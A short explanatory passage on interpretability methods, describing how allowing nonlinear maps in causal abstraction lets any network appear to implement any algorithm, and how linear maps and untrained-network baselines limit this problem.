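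The problem is much worse if the map between activations and variables can be any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network then matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough map can recover the input from the activations and run the algorithm itself. In one experiment, language models with random weights got a perfect score for matching an algorithm that completes a sentence with the right name, although the models could not do this task.

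Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but may miss variables that a network represents in another way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations but reports no known nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network at least shows how much of a high score comes from the map.
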